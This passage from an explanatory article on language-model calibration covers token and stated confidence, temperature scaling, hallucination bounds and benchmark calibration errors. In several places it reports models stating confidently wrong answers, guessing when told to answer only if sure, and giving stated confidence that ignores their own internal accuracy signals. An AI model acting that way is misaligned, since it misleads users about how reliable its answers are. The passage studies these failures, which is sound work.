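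The chat format may also contribute. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it. A test such as P(True), which shows a model a proposed answer, could therefore give different results for "Fincher" depending on whether the answer appears to come from the model or the user.

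Miscalibrated probabilities can still help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Chen, Didisheim and Somoza (2026), in *Out of the Black Box*, asked GPT-4o, a post-trained model, whether each of 100,000 news items was good or bad for a company's share price. They measured its confidence from the token probabilities and checked its answers against the share price on the same day. Of the most confident fifth of answers, 64.7% were right, compared with about 51% of the least confident fifth, which is close to chance. Chen and colleagues use only the order of the confidences, because they consider the probabilities of current models too concentrated to interpret literally. Share prices are very noisy, so a model could read the news well and still be right only 64.7% of the time.

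### Reasoning models and newer training methods

Much of the training of reasoning models rewards correct answers, which should concentrate probability on fewer outputs. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, report that this training makes models too confident in wrong answers. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also describes these models as systematically overconfident.

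The token confidence of these models is also hard to interpret. In the earlier example of a reasoning model, token confidence was about 0.99, but only about 80% of the runs were right. Sample frequency would show the disagreement between runs, but measuring it takes many long, expensive runs.

Researchers outside AI companies often can't measure token confidence. Chen and colleagues call token probabilities a standard output of most models, and had access to them for GPT-4o. But the error message quoted earlier shows that OpenAI's software does not return them for GPT-5 series reasoning models. Anyone with the hardware can compute them for open models such as gpt-oss-20b. Since none of the nine releases that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed came with calibration results, there is little public evidence on whether the newest commercial models are better calibrated than older ones.

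Several new training methods are designed to restore calibration. Ma and colleagues argue that there is a basic conflict between training for accuracy and training for calibration. In the example with two answers, the reward keeps pushing $q$ above 0.7, while calibration requires $q$ to stay at 0.7. Their method, DCPO, separates the two goals. They report that on mathematics and programming, DCPO is as accurate as GRPO, a common form of reward training, and better calibrated than the other methods they tried.

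*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* proposes CREDO, a method that reserves two extra tokens for confidence. The model's confidence is the probability of one token relative to the other, and training adjusts it to match whether the answer was right. Accuracy and calibration both improved on mathematics and programming. This is consistent with Ma and colleagues, because the answer's own probability no longer has to serve as the confidence. A model could give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 while the reserved tokens give a confidence of 0.7. Other methods, including *RL-ARC* (2026), reward a model for stating well-calibrated confidence in words.

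The methods' own developers reported these results. The methods also don't fix the original problem, because a separate confidence signal can be accurate while the answer token's probability is still much too high.

### Why a calibrated model makes false statements

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, argue that a calibrated pre-trained model must produce some hallucinations, or plausible but false statements, even if its training text contains no errors. Their argument is about arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts, such as who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday.

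Suppose, for example, that a model trains on 100 million true statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are about people who appear only once. The share of items seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new, a statistical rule that goes back to Alan Turing. So about 20% of future birthday statements will be about people the model has never seen. A model that matches the text will give a date for such people about as often as the text does. But it has no information about which date is right, so the date it gives will be wrong about 364 times in 365.

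Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". Let $s$ be the share of training examples whose question appears only once with a real answer, $E$ the number of wrong answers to each question, and $N$ the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

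In the birthday example, $s$ is 0.20, the second term is 0.005 and the third is 0.015, so the error rate is at least 0.18 minus $\delta$. With only a million examples, the third term would be 0.118 and the lower bound would fall to about 0.08. The 2023 version has a much larger constant, which would make its term for the ratio of true to false statements 300/364, or 0.82, so it would give no useful lower bound for birthdays. It is useful only when false statements outnumber true ones by much more than they do here.

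The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration by comparing how often the model assigns a probability above a certain threshold to training examples and to its own outputs. Kalai and colleagues show that if $\delta$ isn't zero, scaling the probabilities above that threshold up or down would improve the log score. They therefore expect $\delta$ to be small after pre-training. They apply the same reasoning as Błasiok and colleagues' theorem, but to a single adjustment.

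A calibrated model can still be wrong often. A model that gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365 is perfectly calibrated, because each date is right 1/365 of the time. False statements appear when the software draws one of those dates and prints it as an answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in autumn. Measuring sample frequency would have revealed the guessing, since all three answers differed.

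The result depends on the strong assumptions that the training text contains no errors, that each true answer is random and independent of the others, and that the questions come from the same source as the training examples. Kalai and colleagues argue that errors in the text would only increase the model's errors. Independence is harder to defend, because real facts constrain each other. For example, a model that has never read who directed a 1950 film can still rule out David Fincher, who was born in 1962.

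The argument also covers fewer errors than the title of the 2023 paper suggests. Kalai and Vempala say there is no statistical reason for pre-training to cause false statements about facts that appear many times, or about arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule. Many texts name the director of Fight Club, so a model that gets this wrong does so for some other reason. The same is true of invented references to articles and books, because most real publications are mentioned in several places.

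Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, question whether calibration is what causes models to make false statements. They define innovation as the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. Under Kalai and Vempala's main assumptions, a calibrated model with a lot left to learn must innovate, and a model that innovates will very probably make false statements, whether or not it is calibrated. Making a model less calibrated therefore doesn't help if it still produces new statements. More training data alone doesn't remove the problem either.

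Their result shares a limitation with the original framework. A statement counts as true only if it could appear in the source of the training text, so a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it stated a fact that Wikipedia lacks. All unseen statements are equally likely to be true in this framework, so a model can't do better than chance by reasoning from what it has read. How far the result applies to real models depends on how many of their new statements are guesses about arbitrary facts.

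A model can avoid false statements by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know". It makes no false statements, but it is badly calibrated as a model of text because people rarely write that way. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for pre-trained models.

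Kalai and Vempala suggest that post-training trades calibration for fewer false statements, and cite the GPT-4 plots. The plots are weak evidence for this because they show confidence on multiple-choice questions, whereas their theorem is about the statements a model generates, a difference Kalai and Vempala note. Losing calibration also doesn't guarantee fewer false statements. The reward training that Ma and colleagues studied made models more confident in their wrong answers.

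Kalai and colleagues argue that models still make false statements after post-training because of the way developers test them. A peer-reviewed version of the argument appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

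"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that each question state a confidence target $t$, with one point for a correct answer, zero for abstaining, and a deduction of $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer would lose nine points. A model with an 80% chance of being right would then expect to lose one point by answering, while a model with a 95% chance would expect to gain half a point. To do well on such a test, a model must be able to distinguish these two cases.

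## What temperature scaling changes and what it leaves alone

The word "temperature" refers to two different things in work on language models. The sampling temperature is a setting that the user chooses before the software generates text. Temperature scaling is a way to improve calibration, in which a researcher works out the temperature from questions with known answers. Both divide every logit by a number $T$ before applying softmax:

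$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 shrinks the gaps between logits and evens out the probabilities, and one below 1 does the opposite. In the running example, a temperature of 4 turns the logits of 4, 2 and 1 into 1, 0.5 and 0.25:

| | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.980 | 0.844 | 0.481 |
| Probably | 0.018 | 0.114 | 0.292 |
| No | 0.002 | 0.042 | 0.227 |
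| Share of "Yes" against "No" alone | 0.998 | 0.953 | 0.679 |

Users raise the sampling temperature to get more varied text. Keeling and Street give the example of "The cat sat on the", which a model will usually continue with "mat" or "chair" at a low temperature but may continue with "train" or "pear" at a high one. Users can choose this setting without a set of known correct answers, and it has no correct value.

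A temperature that calibrates a model can be useless for generating text. Suppose the vocabulary in the running example also contains 50,000 irrelevant tokens, each with a logit of −12. At a temperature of 1 they share about 0.5% of the probability, but at 4 they share 99.8%, so the model would almost always generate nonsense. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports this effect in real models. At a sampling temperature of 3, none of them produced more than 30% valid outputs, and at 5 almost no outputs were valid. Researchers calibrating a model on multiple-choice questions avoid the problem by applying softmax only to the tokens for the answer options.

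### How researchers fit the temperature

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues popularized temperature scaling in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). They worked with image and document classifiers, most of which were overconfident. They trained each network at a temperature of 1, froze it, and then chose the temperature that gave the best log score on examples held out from training. Finding the temperature takes a fraction of a second because it is a single number.

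For example, suppose a model answers 100 held-out yes-or-no questions, and the gap between its two logits is always 3. At a temperature of 1, its confidence is 0.95 on every question, but it gets only 73 right, and its average log score is 0.86. Raising the temperature to 3 lowers its confidence to 0.73 and improves its average log score to 0.58. No other temperature gives a noticeably better score.

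Mattei and Loureiro (2026) explain in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that, at the best temperature, the log score expected from the model's own probabilities equals its actual score. In the example, the expected score at a temperature of 1 is 0.19, far better than the actual 0.86. They also prove that a single best temperature exists if the model gets at least one held-out question wrong. If it gets them all right, the score keeps improving as the temperature falls towards zero, where the model would be completely certain of every answer. This is a risk with small sets of questions, and one remedy is to forbid temperatures below 1.

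Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling reduced the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3% on a set of photographs in 100 categories. A more flexible method, which fits a matrix of numbers, raised the network's ECE from 16.5% to 25.5% because it overfitted the held-out examples. Temperature scaling did less for a network that sorted news articles into 20 topics, where ECE fell from 8.0% to 4.1%.

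For a pre-trained language model, the best temperature should usually be close to 1 on text like its training data, because training would probably have made such a simple adjustment already if it improved the log score. This reasoning no longer applies after post-training. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) needed a temperature of 4.1 for GPT-4o, whose confidence they wanted to compare with its decisions to decline questions. They turned SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, into a four-option multiple-choice test and fitted the temperature on 1,000 questions. They used another 1,000 for the main experiment, on which GPT-4o got 63.7% right. With the fitted temperature, they report an ECE of 0.046 and an AUROC of 0.90.

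Kumaran and colleagues chose the temperature that minimized ECE instead of the log score. The two can give different temperatures, and ECE has the disadvantages described earlier, including its dependence on bins. A temperature of 4.1 is a large correction by either standard. If GPT-4o gives one option a probability of 0.99 and splits the rest evenly among the other three, scaling lowers its confidence in that option to 0.57.

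### Which rankings survive

Dividing by a positive number never changes which of two logits is larger. In the running example, "Yes" comes first, "Probably" second and "No" third at every temperature. Temperature scaling therefore can't change a model's top answer or its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. It also can't correct a model that ranks a wrong director above Fincher.

Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other linear method has this property. A linear method multiplies the logits by fixed numbers, adds fixed numbers to them, or does both. For example, adding 4 to the logit of "No" in the running example would raise it to 5 and change the model's answer. They also show that, when one option clearly has the highest probability, temperature scaling reaches a given level of uncertainty with the smallest possible change to the distribution, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence,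 a standard way to quantify how much two distributions differ.

Comparing confidence across different questions is less straightforward. With two options, the confidence in the top answer is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-g/T}}$$

where $g$ is the gap between the logits. A larger gap gives higher confidence at any temperature, so the order of the questions is fixed and AUROC can't change. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, use this formula for tasks such as judging which of two patches in an image has more contrast.

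With more options, the confidence depends on several gaps, and these can trade places in importance. Consider two questions with four options each:

| | Logits | Top probability at T = 1 | Top probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 2, 1.5, −10, −10 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Question B | 2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.87 |

Question A has one close rival to the top answer, while question B has three weaker rivals. The model is more confident about A at a temperature of 1 and about B at 0.5, and the order changes at about 0.91. A low temperature almost eliminates the weak rivals but leaves the close one, whereas a high temperature gives more weight to the number of rivals. If the model is right about A and wrong about B, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the AUROC for this pair from 1 to 0.

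Raising the temperature can also change whether the model is more confident about A or B. If all the logits in the table were twice as large, the model would be more confident about B at a temperature of 1 and about A at a temperature of 2.

Temperature scaling can change AUROC when questions have more than two options, although papers often say that it doesn't. Kumaran and colleagues say AUROC is unchanged in their GPT-4o study, which used four-option questions. Their AUROC of 0.90 is still valid because they calculated it at the fitted temperature, but it could differ at a temperature of 1. For example, GPT-4o might give the top answer a probability of 0.99 on each of two questions. If the remaining 0.01 goes to one other option on the first question and is split equally among three on the second, the scaled confidences are 0.75 and 0.57. Whether such cases noticeably change AUROC has to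 be measured for each set of questions.

### Where a single temperature fails

Guo and colleagues assumed that the held-out examples came from the same source as the examples the model would later face. People ask a language model about almost anything, so this assumption rarely holds. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that a temperature fitted on one subject generally doesn't work for another. They suggest this may be because one number is too simple a correction, because the model itself isn't suited to any universal temperature, or because the fit depends too much on the questions used.

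A single temperature also can't fix overconfidence and underconfidence at once. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.8 on every question, and is right on 70% of history questions and 90% of film questions. With equal numbers of each, its overall ECE is 0, but its ECE on each subject is 0.1. A higher temperature would improve its calibration on history questions but worsen it on film questions.

*Chinese Decision* (2026), which presents a family of models that output probabilities for decisions, reports the same effect. In one of the models, temperature scaling lowered the overall ECE from 1.07% to 0.28%, but the ECE in every subject area was between 1.1% and 4.0%. The paper recommends a separate temperature for each area, which is possible only if the software has the subject area of each question.

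Temperature scaling sometimes lowers ECE only by making the confidences less informative. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) reports large improvements from scaling, including a fall in ECE from 0.466 to 0.105 for one model on one task. But on several social-science tasks, the fitted temperature was the highest the researchers allowed, which happens when a model's confidence is only weakly related to whether it is right. At a very high temperature, every option gets almost the same probability, so the model resembles the forecaster who always said 0.6.

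Scaling also can't lower a model's confidence in its top answer below chance, which is 0.25 with four options. If people widely believe the wrong answers to a set of questions, a model may get 90% of them wrong, and no temperature would lower its confidence to match its 10% accuracy.

Temperature scaling keeps the ranking of tokens at each step, but it can change the ranking of answers that are several tokens long, because the software applies the temperature to one token at a time. Suppose a model asked who directed Fight Club starts with "David" with a probability of 0.4, always followed by "Fincher". Otherwise it starts with "James", followed by "Cameron" or "Mangold" with equal probability. Fincher is the most likely answer, at 0.4 against 0.3 for each of the others. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "James" rises from 0.6 to 0.69, so Cameron and Mangold each have about 0.35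 and Fincher, at 0.31, becomes the least likely answer.

Applying the temperature to whole answers would keep Fincher first, with a probability of 0.47. This is impractical for long replies because the software would have to add up the probabilities of every possible reply. When the temperature is applied token by token, lowering it can also, oddly, make replies more varied. Mattei and Loureiro show this in a model with only two tokens in its vocabulary and replies of two tokens.

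### Temperatures that adapt

Several methods vary the temperature with the input. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, trained a small add-on to predict a temperature for each token. They reported that it improved calibration by 10–50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses a separate network to infer a temperature for each task from the language model's outputs, which is meant to handle new questions without refitting.

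*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) takes a less ambitious approach and refits the temperature for each model and set of questions. It justifies this as a light form of the adaptation pre-trained models usually go through before being used in a new area. That is reasonable for a company that knows what its users will ask, but it doesn't help with a general-purpose assistant.

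Jin and colleagues change the model itself with CALM, a method that trains it to spread its probabilities more widely while still doing well on the training questions. They tested CALM on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, all poorly calibrated after training on human preferences. They report good calibration on multiple-choice and free-text questions, with the clearest advantage on subjects outside the training data. However, CALM pushes models towards lower confidence, so it could worsen calibration in models that are already underconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues found that some post-trained models are underconfident on school mathematics.

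Adaptive methods lose some of the guarantees of a single temperature. If a calibrator uses a temperature of 1 for film questions and 4 for history questions, the same logit gap of 3 between two options gives a confidence of 0.95 on film and 0.68 on history. The order of confidence across questions can therefore change even when each question has only two options. This can improve discrimination, but the improvement comes from the calibrator's ability to recognize history questions.

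### The objection from the user's settings

Keeling and Street use temperature to argue against reading a model's credences from its answers. They argue that a model's credences, if it has any, would be encoded in its weights, the numbers learned in training, so a user couldn't alter them by changing a setting. But the distribution of answers depends on the temperature, which the user chooses. A hundred runs of the running example give about 84 "Yes" answers at a temperature of 1 and about 48 at a temperature of 4. Keeling and Street conclude that the distribution can't reliably indicate the model's credence.

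Both premises are plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them alone. A driver can set a speedometer to miles or kilometres, and the number still reliably indicates the car's speed to anyone who knows the setting. Similarly, someone who knows that the temperature was 4 can work out from the probabilities 0.481, 0.292 and 0.227 that the largest logit was 2 above the second and 3 above the third, so the user's choice of temperature hasn't destroyed any information about the model.

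Unlike miles and kilometres, which are two ways to state the same speed, 0.95 and 0.68 are different degrees of belief, and the logit gaps alone don't determine which is the model's credence. With two options per question, the gaps do determine whether the model is surer of its answer to one question than to another. With four options, this comparison can depend on the temperature, as it does for questions A and B.

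Keeling and Street offer a reply on behalf of those who attribute credences to models. The temperature used in training, typically 1, is not arbitrary, because training compared the model's probabilities at that temperature with real text and corrected them. The reply doesn't depend on the temperature being 1. If developers had trained the model at a temperature of 2, it could have learned logits of 8, 4 and 2, and "Yes" would still have had a probability of 0.844 at the training temperature.

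The method of drawing tokens raises the same objection. In top-p sampling, the software keeps just enough of the most likely tokens for their total probability to pass a threshold $p$. With a threshold of 0.8, only "Yes" remains in the running example, and all 100 runs give the same answer. With a threshold of 0.9, "Yes" and "Probably" remain, and "Yes" appears in about 88 runs. Top-k sampling, which keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, can also make the answers more consistent than they would be if the software kept every token. Keeling and Street reply that setting $p$ to 1 keeps every token and leaves the learned probabilities undistorted. These settings affect sample frequency but not token confidence, provided the researcher reads the probabilities before the software discards any tokens.

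Given these two replies, Keeling and Street think the distortion problem can be solved, but they see no positive reason to think that the undistorted distribution reveals a credence.

### Is 1 still special after post-training?

The reply works best for pre-trained models, because they are trained with the log score, which rewards probabilities at a temperature of 1 that match what people write. It is harder to apply to GPT-4o, whose confidences at a temperature of 1 were so high that calibrating them required a temperature of 4.1.

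GPT-4o could have real credences and still be overconfident, like the quiz contestant described earlier, so poor calibration alone doesn't refute the reply. The cause of the miscalibration is a more serious problem. Reward training can raise a probability for reasons unrelated to the evidence, as when training on ratings from people who disliked hedging raised the probability of "Yes" from 0.844 to 0.909. Even if this training also runs at a temperature of 1, it doesn't correct the probabilities as estimates of which word comes next, so there is much less reason to treat 1 as special.

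Temperature scaling can't undo such changes either. In that example, the raters' dislike of "Probably" lowered its logit from 2 to 1, the same as the logit of "No". Equal logits stay equal at every temperature, so no temperature restores the original probabilities of 0.114 and 0.042.

The fitted temperature makes confidence match accuracy, but it depends on which questions the researcher chose and on whether she minimized ECE or the log score. If she replaced some physics questions with history questions, the fitted temperature could change, and with it the model's supposed credence that Fincher directed Fight Club. By Keeling and Street's first premise, a credence that belongs to the model can't depend on her choice of questions, so matching accuracy isn't enough to make the fitted temperature the one that gives the model's credences.

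### Whose number is the calibrated confidence?

Researchers describe scaled confidence in incompatible ways. In the GPT-4o study, Kumaran and colleagues call it an "external readout" of the model's internal confidence. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification* says that fitting a temperature "adjusts the model's beliefs". The second description is hard to defend for a frozen model. Fitting a temperature doesn't change the model's weights, and it doesn't change its multiple-choice answers if the software always picks the most likely option.

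A bookmaker who knows the contestant's record might offer odds based on 60% whenever she says she is 95% sure. The 60% is a good estimate of how often she is right, and it is based partly on what she says, but it is the bookmaker's credence, and hers is still 95%. Similarly, when scaling turns GPT-4o's 0.99 into 0.57, the 0.57 is the confidence of the model together with its calibrator.

Guo and colleagues implemented temperature scaling as an extra step between the logits and softmax, but a developer could get the same result by dividing the weights of the model's last layer by 4.1. The scaled confidence of 0.57 would then be encoded in the weights and appear at a temperature of 1, although everything the model computed before the last layer would be the same. If 0.57 wasn't the model's credence before this edit, it is difficult to see why it would be afterwards. Being encoded in the weights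 is therefore not enough to make a number a credence.

In their study of two-option tasks, Kumaran and colleagues point out that a well-calibrated score can reflect either the evidence the model has about the question or just a rough preference that happens to predict accuracy. They use separate tests to distinguish the two.

Calibration methods differ in how much they contribute to the calibrated number. A single temperature sets only the scale, so all differences in confidence between questions come from the model's logits. An adaptive calibrator can contribute much more. In the extreme case, it could classify each question by subject, look up how often the model is right on that subject, and choose whatever temperature produces that figure. The calibrated confidence that Fincher directed Fight Club would then be the model's average accuracy on film questions, and would be the same for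 every other film.

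## How well stated confidence matches accuracy, and where it comes from

Researchers ask models for their confidence in several ways. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* prompts the model for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct". Researchers may instead ask for a whole number from 0 to 99, a single digit, or a phrase such as "almost certain", which they then convert to a number. The model may give its rating along with the answer, in a second step, or before answering.

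*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans, 2022) was an early work on training models to state their confidence. In 2023, Katherine Tian, Eric Mitchell and colleagues reported that stated confidence was better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling. In 2024, Miao Xiong, Zhiyuan Hu and colleagues found that agreement among sampled answers did better than stated confidence. Cacioli notes in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) that both the 2023 and 2024 studies still found poor calibration when models were simply asked for a number.

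The wording of an answer affects the confidence a model states in it. TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, lists several accepted forms of each answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, models stated a confidence 0.114 higher for the standard form than for the first alternative on the list, although both were correct. For example, a model might state higher confidence that "David Fincher" directed Fight Club than that "David Andrew Leo Fincher" did. The standard form was also much closer to the models' own wording of the answer.

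The scale on which a model states its confidence also matters. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* trained Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, to report its confidence in different formats. On subjects outside its training, "low", "medium" and "high" gave a lower ECE than probabilities to two decimal places, but they separated right answers from wrong ones less well, with an AUROC of 0.64 against 0.69. This may be partly because a scale with only three values produces many ties between right and wrong answers.

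Without special training, models use little of the confidence scale. Cacioli asked Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, 1,000 trivia questions. It got 57% right but gave near-maximum confidence on 98% of the questions. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.55 (chance is 0.5).

### Frontier models on Humanity's Last Exam

Recent calibration figures for large commercial models come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in 2025. Developers rarely publish such figures themselves.

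Scale AI calculates the exam's calibration error from each model's stated confidence, using root-mean-square error instead of ECE. It squares the gap in each bin, averages the squares and takes the square root. For the earlier example with gaps of 0.1 and 0.2, this gives 0.158, compared with an ECE of 0.15. Root-mean-square error is never lower than ECE when both use the same bins.

Wikiwand's *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces Scale AI's results as of 1 May 2026. The last column below adds each model's accuracy and root-mean-square error. A model's average confidence can't be higher than this sum, because the error is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

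| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Highest possible average confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 | 97 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 82 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6 | 50 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 | 83 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 91 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3 | 79 | 87 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 4.5 | 77 | 82 |
| Nova Pro | 4.4 | 80 | 84 |

Errors this large on such hard questions almost certainly mean overconfidence. The better models have lower errors, but this could be entirely because they get more answers right. GPT-5.4 Pro's error is 39 points lower than Mistral Medium 3's, and its accuracy is 40 points higher. Two models that both stated 82% confidence on every question would produce almost exactly these figures. The same is true of GPT-5.4 Pro and its predecessor GPT-5 Pro, which had an accuracy of 31.6% and an error of 49% in the February results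 reproduced in another encyclopedia page, *Humanity's Last Exam*. But Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 Pro have similar accuracy and errors that differ by 13 points, so most of that difference must come from the confidence they state.

These figures are a poor guide to calibration on everyday questions, because the exam's creators screened out questions that the leading models of the time could answer. This screening can make even a well-calibrated model look overconfident. The answer key also contains mistakes. In 2025 the research organization FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. Chemistry, biology and medicine make up 18% of the exam, so this would affect only about 5% of all answers, too few to explain errors of 38% or more. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a revised version from September 2026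 replaces some easy questions with harder ones, so its results won't be directly comparable with those in the table.

### The same answers, measured differently

Studies disagree on whether stated or token confidence is better, partly because they measure token confidence differently. The probability of "David Fincher", for example, depends on the text before it, which can be the question alone or a prompt that asks for a short guess and a confidence.

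*Same Answer, Different Confidence* reports how much this choice matters. Five open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, answered questions from four sets, which makes 20 combinations. Each reply contained an answer and a stated confidence. The researchers then kept the answers, the stated confidences and the verdicts fixed, and calculated the token confidence of the same answers after different prompts, correcting for length with the nth root. Accuracy was above 50% in half of the combinations. The averages were:

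| | Stated confidence | Token confidence after the bare question | Token confidence after the original prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.702 | 0.568 | 0.757 |
| ECE | 0.433 | 0.309 | 0.308 |

From the same answers, a researcher would conclude that stated confidence is better at separating right answers from wrong ones with the bare question, but worse with the original prompt. A change of scale alone can't explain this reversal, because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences.

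The two average ECEs for token confidence are almost equal, but the errors go in opposite directions. After the bare question, average token confidence was 0.149, which was too low in 18 of the 20 combinations. After the original prompt it was 0.732, which was too high in all 20. Token confidence therefore tends to have a lower ECE after the bare question when the questions are hard, and after the original prompt when they are easy. In 8 of the 20 combinations, the prompt clearly changed whether stated or token confidence had the lower ECE.

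Most of the change in AUROC came from the instruction to give only a short answer. A likely reason is that chat models tend to answer a bare question in a full sentence. A model that would name David Fincher later in the sentence may still be unlikely to start with his name, so the token confidence for "David Fincher" partly reflects how the model phrases its answers. Results from multiple-choice questions fit this explanation, because AUROC changed much less when every answer was a single letter, and the prompt never changed which signal discriminated better.

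*Same Answer, Different Confidence* recommends that, when a model scores its own answers, token confidence be calculated after the prompt that produced those answers. This is sensible for an engineer, who knows which prompt the software will use, but it doesn't give an answer a single token confidence independent of the prompt.

### Where a stated confidence comes from

A model could compute a confidence rating, such as 95%, when the prompt asks for one, by processing the question and answer again. Or it could assess the answer while producing it, store the result and read it out later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested both explanations, mainly on Gemma 3 27B and TriviaQA.

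The prompt contained a question, the model's own answer, a line break and then instructions for rating the answer. The instructions ended in a colon, and the model gave its rating as the next token. In a transformer, information passes only from earlier positions to later ones, so the instructions can't affect the vector at the line break before them. If changing that vector changes the rating, the model must have computed something relevant to its confidence before it processed the instructions.

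Kumaran and colleagues found directions in the model's vectors that separate high-confidence answers from low-confidence ones, then shifted the vector at a single token position along those directions. Shifting it at the line break raised or lowered the model's confidence rating, with the largest effect in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, the largest effect came later, in layers 30 to 35. Shifting it at the token right after the line break did not change the rating. We would expect this pattern if the model stores an assessment at the line break and later copies it to the colon.

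In another experiment, researchers replaced the vectors at the answer's tokens with an average over other answers, and the confidence rating fell to the lowest category. Restoring the original vector at the line break, in a single layer, reversed part of the drop, even though the answer's vectors were still averaged. Restoring the vector at the colon in a late layer reversed nearly all of it, which is less surprising because the model computes the rating directly from that vector.

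Swapping line-break vectors between questions tested whether the line break stores confidence or only the answer, from which the model would work out its confidence afterwards. Putting the vector from a question with a low rating into a question with a high rating lowered the rating, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. The reverse swap raised it. Swaps between questions with similar ratings had much smaller effects, so the vector carries information about confidence that can be transferred from one question to another.

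Finally, Kumaran and colleagues cut connections that carry information between positions. Cutting those from the question and answer to the colon changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did, so the model was not reassessing the answer at that point. With a shorter prompt, cutting the connection from the line break to the colon changed about 21%. Cutting those from the answer to the line break changed about 20%, in earlier layers. With the original prompt, however, cutting the connection from the line break to the colon had no effect. They suggest that the information also travels through the hundred or more tokens of instructions in between. They describe the stored assessment as the main source of the rating but not the only one.

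They found broadly the same pattern on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, in Qwen 2.5 7B, and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model. But in Magistral, erasing the information at the line break made little difference, apparently because the model's written reasoning held copies of that information.

The stored assessment contains information beyond the answer's token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the line-break vector explained 38%. Changing the vector just before the answer, from which the model computes the logits for the first answer token, had no effect on stated confidence. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question separately from producing the answer.

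Although stated confidence involves a separate evaluation of the answer, in the same experiments it distinguished right answers from wrong ones slightly less well than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens did (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75). Some of the additional information in stated confidence must therefore be about something other than whether the answer is right.

### Two directions and an overconfidence circuit

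In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) compared a model's stated confidence with the accuracy predicted from its internal vectors. They asked Qwen2.5-7B each question 50 times and fitted a linear rule that uses the model's internal vector to predict how often it answers correctly. The rule takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, so its weights define a direction. Its predictions correlated with the model's actual accuracy at 0.80, although the prompts hadn't mentioned confidence. A second rule predicted the confidence the model stated when asked only how likely it was to answer correctly.

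Miao and Ungar then compared the two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity stayed below 0.04 in every layer. They conclude that the model contains good information about its own accuracy but doesn't use it when stating a confidence.

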